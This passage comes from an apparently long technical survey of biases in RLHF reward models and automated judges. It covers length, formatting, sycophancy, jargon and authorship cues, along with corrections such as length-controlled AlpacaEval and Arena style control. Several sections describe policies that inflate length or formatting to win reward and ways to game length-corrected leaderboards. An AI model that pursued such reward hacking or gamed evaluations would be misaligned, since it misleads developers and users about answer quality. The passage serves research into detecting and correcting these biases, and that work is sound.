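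Singhal and colleagues first tried changing PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, dropped long responses from training, subtracted a penalty for length and rescaled the rewards. In every run that worked, responses still ended up longer than before PPO, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. Dropping or penalising long responses often stopped the reward from rising. The changes did avoid some needless length. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 to 128 tokens, and the shorter responses still won 49 per cent of comparisons with those from standard PPO.

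Changing the preference data had larger but less consistent effects. One method discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat standard PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the training pairs.

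Another method added pairs in which a response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any of the datasets. After PPO, the policies still wrote longer responses than they had before it.

Shen and colleagues tried to capture the preference for longer responses in a second, smaller model. They jointly trained reward models of 7 billion and 560 million parameters to predict the label from their combined outputs. The small model had a higher learning rate and received input with added noise, which obscured the meaning and left mostly crude features such as length. When PPO used only the large model as its reward, Alpaca's responses grew by 14 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under standard PPO. Human annotators gave them a 57 per cent win rate against standard PPO, with ties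 counted as half. When PPO used only the small model, responses grew by 33 per cent. The method does not target length specifically, so the small model may also learn other simple features, including useful ones.

For DPO, Park and colleagues added a length term to the comparison inside the loss:

loss = −log σ( usual DPO difference + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of its win, so the policy learns less from the pair. It learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won. At similar response lengths, the correction improved win rates by nearly 20 per cent on the helpful-and-harmless data. However, Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others.

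### Whether people want longer answers

These corrections all assume that the preference for length is at least partly a mistake, but people may choose longer answers for the information in them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency. Information mass, measured as conditional entropy, is roughly how much the text adds given the prompt.

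In one study, GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions and then judged those answers against its ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times in a row were longer but contained no extra information, and they lost more often than they won. Answers with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, so GPT-4 was not simply favouring longer answers. Detailed answers won 66 per cent of the time, and concise ones only 16 per cent. Human judges gave similar results, at 62 and 11 per cent.

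Entropy doesn't measure whether the reader needed the extra information. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people preferred a shorter one.

A second approach changes a response's length but not its content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini lengthened or shortened the responses by adding or removing filler, repetition and roundabout phrasing, and a classifier filtered out rewrites that changed the meaning. A reward model then ranked the original and edited pairs. In 47 per cent of cases, most of the rewrites reversed the model's ranking.

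This is direct evidence that length can decide a comparison. The sample left out every pair in which the shorter response won, so the 47 per cent figure does not apply to preference data as a whole. In the other 53 per cent, changing the length did not usually reverse the ranking. A reward model can thus respond to both useful detail and padding, and the total correlation between length and reward does not show how much each contributes.

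### The shape of the relation

Many corrections for length assume that each additional token raises the reward by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, which allowed the relation to take any shape. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore subtract more from long responses than their length had added.

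They then trained the reward model to predict the human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternated between training the two networks so that the small one could pick up any remaining dependence on length. The table gives the reward models' accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
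|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the errors became more evenly distributed. The figures imply that the corrected models still preferred the longer response in about 57 and 54 per cent of pairs, close to the labellers' 58 per cent. Training with DPO on labels from the corrected Qwen model also led to shorter responses, averaging 174 tokens instead of 254.

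The goal of the correction remains disputed. The training objective treats any correlation between length and reward as an error, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preferences are independent of length. They point out that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for a long answer. The fitted curve does not settle this, since it may level off because the bias stops growing or because most questions in this dataset need no more than about 100 tokens. A network given only the length cannot distinguish between these explanations.

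### Length-controlled evaluation

The same bias affects the tests that compare finished models. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions, ranks models on a leaderboard by their win rate against a fixed baseline. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version, compares the responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own baseline responses was 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

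Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term )

The model term represents the general difference in quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The difference in length is d, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out for large values, a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The weight φ measures how much length influences the judge's decisions about this model. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. For example, if the length term is 0.8 and the other two add up to −0.4, the predicted chance of winning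 is 60 per cent with the length term and 40 per cent without it.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent across the same instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, rose 20 places in the rankings, and Claude 3 Opus rose five. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, whose responses were more than twice as long as that GPT-4 version's, fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for length.

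The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The result suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the human voters did, but the voters may favour length too.

A developer can exploit the correction by cutting a model's responses to a few characters except where they are already good. The regression then attributes the losses to length and removes them from the score. This raised one model's score from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent, and with a limit on the size of φ the score was still 12.2 per cent. Ordinary changes in length also affect the score somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent depending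 on the length requested.

Hu and colleagues object that correcting for length afterwards cannot recover what people would have preferred. They propose giving the judge a reference answer about as long as the model's. The table shows GPT-4's win rates, in per cent, under three instructions.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | Length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
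|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 24-point gap between the first two columns for concise answers. But the regression is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so the votes with matched references are a better standard for judging it. The regression differs from those votes by 2 to 10 points, while the judge with matched references differs by about one point. However, matching requires a set of reference answers at every length, and rewriting an answer to fit a length can change its quality.

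Hu and colleagues also used length-matched references to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. For three sizes of the open model Tülu 2, DPO raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points and the length-matched win rate by 3.2 to 7.0. Between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained, a much larger share than one would expect from the within-bin gains on WebGPT and RLCD.

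Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate to test corrections for length bias. Zhao and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2026) both reported it alongside the ordinary win rate.

### Whether the bias persists

Kim and colleagues tested an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The model agreed with people only 25 per cent of the time. Retraining it on pairs with controlled length and content removed most of the bias and raised agreement to 49 per cent, which is still no better than guessing. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote responses about half as long and had a length-controlled win rate of 37 per cent, up from 19. The underlying model dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

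Newer judge models differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them with padded answers, which were longer but no better, and truncated answers, which were shorter and worse. Three judges favoured padding, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. They also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, so their choices also reflected quality. Claude slightly preferred answers without padding, scoring −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96 per cent of the time.

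*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them.

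## Lists, bold text, emojis and tone

Surface features other than length can also sway a comparison. Chatbots usually write in Markdown, a notation that turns plain symbols into headings, bold text and lists, and their answers vary in tone. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted such features in preference data and tested how judges respond to them. They looked at seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone.

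### Seven patterns in data and judges

The count covered four datasets: about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4, and a mixture of 700,000 pairs from open datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Zhang and colleagues report that only GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, and that its preferences were usually stronger than people's. However, people had the stronger preference for exclamation marks, which appeared in 18.5 per cent of the responses they chose and 15.8 per cent of those they rejected, compared with 23.3 and 21.8 per cent for GPT-4.

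The patterns were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average score determined the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format has less influence when GPT-4 scores specific criteria than when it judges which response is better overall.

Counts like these can't separate the effect of format from that of quality, since a stronger model may both use more lists and give better answers. The researchers therefore took responses that contained a pattern and compared each with a copy that differed only in having the pattern removed, using 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of six judges preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference would usually score between 43 and 57 per cent.

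| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

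GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, an open judge model, favoured every pattern. The others favoured only some, and several clearly penalised emojis or an affirmative tone. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the 700,000-pair mixture, preferred the version without exclamation marks about 70 per cent of the time. In that mixture, exclamation marks were slightly rarer in chosen responses (15.4 per cent) than in rejected ones (15.9 per cent). OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after further training to remove other biases, preferred lists more strongly than FsfairX did. ArmoRM showed no preference for lists, perhaps because it scores several qualities separately, but it still chose bold text almost every time.

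These win rates measure how consistently a judge favours a pattern, not how much weight the judge gives it. Even a judge that used bold text only to break ties would score close to 100 when the two responses are otherwise identical. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the response with worse content, so format is sometimes more than a tie-breaker, but we can't tell from examples how often this happens.

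### How a few hundred pairs change a reward model

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues traced a format preference from the data to the policy. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, deleted every pair with bold text or lists, and added a few pairs in which the response with bold text or a list always won. They then trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and measured how often it preferred responses with that formatting.

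| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Of the 71,600 pairs, 0.14 per cent is about 100 and 0.70 per cent is about 500. These few examples are enough because the two responses in each pair differ only in format, and the reward model can lower its loss on them only by learning to prefer one format. The other pairs contained no bold text or lists, so they provided no evidence against that preference. The same number of examples would probably have less effect in ordinary preference data, where some well-formatted responses lose.

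The researchers then used the reward models to train policies. They had a chat version of Llama 3 write five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, paired the responses with the highest and lowest reward, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Every resulting policy used more bold text and lists than before, even the one whose reward model was trained on preference data containing neither. That reward model's slight preference for bold text (57.5 per cent) is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of 200, so the increase may have other causes, such as better responses that happened to have more formatting.

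Online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score, increased formatting further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy trained with online DPO used about as much formatting as one trained offline on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, another online method, also led to more formatting than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content, and that it is rewarded for changing its format in each new round.

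### Comparing models with people

A judge that prefers lists is not mistaken if readers prefer them too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same kind of controlled pairs as the models. They studied five features, which they illustrate with answers about the benefits of exercise:

- Length: the answer uses more words.
- Structure: it gives the benefits as a list instead of a sentence.
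- Jargon: it mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" where "healthy blood pressure" would do.
- Sycophancy: it praises the user's question and agrees with its assumptions.
- Vagueness: it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature again. The pair consists of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting, such as a more polished style, should appear in both.

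The control is imperfect. In the example for length, the longer answer mentions 30 minutes of daily aerobic exercise and the stress hormone cortisol, which the shorter one leaves out.

Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, the sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged the first four features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expertise, so the human baseline for vagueness is less independent.

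Write y′ for the version with more of the feature and y for the version with less. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The two measures, averaged over N pairs, are

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(x, y′) > r(x, y) ]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[ r(x, y′) > r(x, y) ] − 1[ most people prefer y′ ] |

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. An ideal model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which need not be 50 per cent.

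Comparing reward models with people requires both overall rates and agreement on individual pairs. The two chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, for example, but disagreed on 41 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with one another. The average annotator sided with the majority in 72 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the feature.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models chose the longer version in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 34 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon in 48 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for people. Their miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with people, exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39 per cent across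 all five features.

Structure gave a very different result. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, the highest skew of the five biases, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only 13 per cent. A test that treated 50 per cent as ideal would have made structure look like the worst bias.

The judge models had a different weakness, choosing the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people were evenly divided. Using a judge model instead of a reward model would therefore replace some biases with others.

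### How far the training data explains the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response contained a list, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. A reward model can learn these imbalances, and the researchers argue that training amplifies them. In the controlled pairs, the average correlation between the features and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

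This explanation works better for some features than for others. The imbalance was largest for structure, where the reward models' choices already matched people's. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the training labels had about the same correlation with the feature as people's choices did in the controlled test. The labels therefore don't explain why the reward models favored vague answers more than people did. This may come from a related feature, since vague answers often cover more topics, or from the models' earlier training.

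To correct this, the researchers added 500 to 1,000 training examples per feature. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label, so that the response with the feature was still the rejected one. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, averaged over the reward models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

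| Feature | Change in skew | Interval | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

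The retrained models chose responses with each of the five features less often, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The small increases in miscalibration for structure and sycophancy could be chance, but they make sense because the response with the feature never wins in the new examples, so the model learns to avoid the feature even where people like it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

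A single training set with 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as the separate training sets. It reduced the skew for length from 60 to 45 per cent, for jargon from 48 to about 23 per cent, and for vagueness from 61 to 39 per cent. It also lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9 per cent.

### Style control on a public leaderboard

Formatting also affects how models rank against one another. The research group LMSYS started Chatbot Arena, which later became the company LMArena and now goes by the name Arena. Its leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry model to people's votes, giving each model a strength s. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style terms to this regression, much as the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval adds one for length:

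P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four features are the numbers of tokens, Markdown headings, bold elements and lists. For each feature f, z is a rescaled version of (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B). Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The weights γ show how much each feature influences the votes. The leaderboard ranks models by s, which estimates their strength when both answers have the same style.

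Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase in the rescaled length difference raises a model's chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent, while a one-unit increase for lists raises it to just under 51 per cent. Without the length term, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

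Even so, the formatting terms moved some models several places. The table shows ranks on the main leaderboard, where models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

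Before the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate ranking based on hard prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. The new order matched the experience of users who had wondered why Claude ranked so low.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression may then attribute part of the benefit to length. The corrected ranking can therefore underrate a model whose answers are long for good reason.

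Arena still uses style control, as its *FAQ* confirms, and has adapted it. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, found the style weights fairly stable over time.

The effects of style vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes about search answers differently, so in August 2025 Arena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the differences. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases unrelated to style in battles that start from an ordinary chat. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when an earlier answer in the chat came from the same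 company.

### Llama 4 and a version tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on LMArena's leaderboard in an experimental version that differed from the one Meta had released. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. It said Meta should have made clear that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy didn't match what it expected of developers. LMArena promised to add the released version and update its rules.

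The tuned experimental version still did well in later votes. In an example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on data published in July 2025, it is ninth and the released version is not in the top ten.

The difference in rank does not show how much of the gain came from style, because such tuning can also make answers more useful and the July ranking does not adjust for style. The problem for users was that they could not download the model that received the score.

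Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the listing until it can retest the model. This rule keeps the score tied to the released model, but developers can still select for whatever voters like by testing several anonymous variants and releasing the one that does best. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

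### When formatting helps the reader

A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and headings help a reader find one point in a long answer. Such formatting is not spurious under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, because removing it would make the response worse. People and reward models agree closely on structure, which suggests that formatting is often useful in this way, at least for the short, single-sentence questions in that test.

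The same list can harm an argument whose steps depend on one another, because it tends to drop the words that connect them. A format's usefulness therefore depends on the prompt, as Arena's experience with search answers also suggests. As in the worked example about length, a reward model can be right about most prompts and still train a policy to use lists everywhere. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that even if people really like a format, a policy can overuse it unless developers limit the effect during training.

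Human choices are an imperfect standard too, because they show what people like at a glance, not whether they understood the answer or could rely on it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated some answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reward model that matched these ratings perfectly would have no miscalibration but would still reward fluent answers that contain errors.

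### Gaming automated judges

If an automated judge predictably favors a certain style, a model can score higher without giving better answers. This can happen unintentionally, because training against such a judge pushes a policy toward that style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of judge models with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of progress unless other tests support it.

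Deleting formatted responses from the training data is the simplest countermeasure for a reward model, but it is expensive. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it removed 57 per cent of the pairs. They also tried a method that keeps the data and divides the reward into a quality score q and a format score f. The sum of the two has to predict the human or GPT-4 label, while an additional loss separates them:

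additional loss = | corr(q, n) | − corr(f, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in a response, and corr is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The loss is lowest when f closely follows the amount of formatting and q is unrelated to it, so that q can serve as the reward. Bold text occurred in fewer than 2 per cent of responses, which made the correlation unstable. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped this loss for batches without it. The table compares the results. Accuracy was measured on RewardBench pairs in which format could not reveal the correct choice.

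| Reward model | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Separate quality and format scores | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Both corrections removed nearly all of the reward model's preference for bold text and lists, but only the second kept the model about as accurate as before. However, the second correction requires someone to name each pattern in advance and write a rule to count it, which is easy for bold text and much harder for vagueness or flattery. Like Zhao and colleagues' correction for length, it also does not separate the useful part of the preference from the rest.

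When Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to rank eight chat models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first and Llama 3 70B fell three places to fifth. A small Llama model still ranked above a version of GPT-4, probably because the reward model was built on Llama and favoured responses from Llama models.

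## Preference pairs written by different models

A reward model built on Llama can favour responses from Llama models because text carries traces of the model that wrote it. Those traces matter more when a response's label depends on which model wrote it. Many developers take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weaker model, so a policy can lower its loss by imitating the strong model's habits and avoiding the weaker model's.

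### Why developers pair strong models with weaker ones

Pairing models this way saves the cost of a judge. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored responses to about 271,000 prompts, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, replaced the judge with the assumption that a larger model writes better answers than a smaller one from the same family. They took chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. After DPO on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the model that wrote the chosen responses was no stronger than the one being trained. Their explanation is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could write better ones itself.

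*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that the method also works for reasoning tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones and a 3-billion-parameter model's as the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines such pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model and finds that the two sources improve different skills.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues also shows how far DPO can exaggerate a difference in style. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1. The researchers used the number of headings as a stand-in for quality, so they counted the increase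 as a success, but DPO would exaggerate any other habit that separates two writers in the same way.

### How authorship predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much a single habit gives away. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in a share p₁ of its responses and the weaker model in a share p₂. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them. Its accuracy is

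accuracy = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose a feature appears in 70 per cent of the strong model's responses and 30 per cent of the weak model's, and the strong model's response is always labelled as preferred. A classifier that picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right in 49 per cent of pairs, wrong in 9 per cent and guessing in the other 42, for an accuracy of 70 per cent. Adding more prompts does not change this figure. A dataset-wide average can also hide the problem. If the strong model uses more bullet points for math and fewer for stories, the two differences may cancel out overall, but within each topic the feature still predicts which model wrote the response. When many models write the responses and a judge picks the winner, each model sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so habits unrelated to quality no longer predict the label.

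A policy can use all such habits at once. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, is

r(x, y) = ln [ p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) ]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model gives to the response. An ideal authorship detector would use the same score. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

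π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [ p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) ]^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, if C is twice as likely as R to write a response, that response's probability rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, about 1,000, relative to a response that both are equally likely to write. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula explains why DPO can push a habit far beyond its level in the chosen responses. The same factor applies whether C is more likely to write the response because of what it knows or because it uses more bullet points.

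Curci and colleagues found strong cues in real pairs. The chosen response was longer in 82 per cent of pairs from two Qwen3 models and in 87 per cent from two Gemma 2 models. Two OLMo 2 models differed little in length, so the researchers looked at formatting, using answers to school math problems. A simple classifier that used 11 formatting features, but not length, separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 0.83 for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 1.00 for a more extreme pair.

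According to an earlier analysis, an average difference in style affects DPO from the first update. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) builds on this analysis and adds pairs that state the same fact in both styles, with the labels reversed, so that the average difference starts at zero. The cue remains if style and factual content are still correlated across pairs.

### Attack success after safety training

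Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the choice of models that write the preference pairs affects safety. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then trained each model with DPO on responses to the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and changed only the source of the pairs.

The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. A reward model picked the responses labelled best and worst in the table.

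| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
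| Best over worst from the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 of the 100 requests harmfully after training with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, and 16 after training only on its own responses. All six models showed the same pattern, as did a second set of runs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The comparison doesn't include scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

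The measure reflects a model's willingness to comply more than whether its output could be used to cause harm. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, one model wrote a paragraph about what such a script should do but included no code, and GPT-4o still rated the response 5. Results on a second measure, based on keywords, are less consistent. Self-generated pairs again do better for Llama 3.1 8B, at 43 per cent against 74, but for Llama 2 7B the two rates are almost equal, at 66 and 64.

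Average scores on general benchmarks changed little with the choice of models that wrote the pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and common sense stayed between 56 and 58 per cent for every source of pairs. These scores come from separate runs on 10,000 general prompts, so they do not describe the safety-trained models. Some individual test scores changed much more than the average. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the newer Mistral model scored 37 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 47 with the original pairs, and 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, up from 39.

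### Loss curves and linear separability

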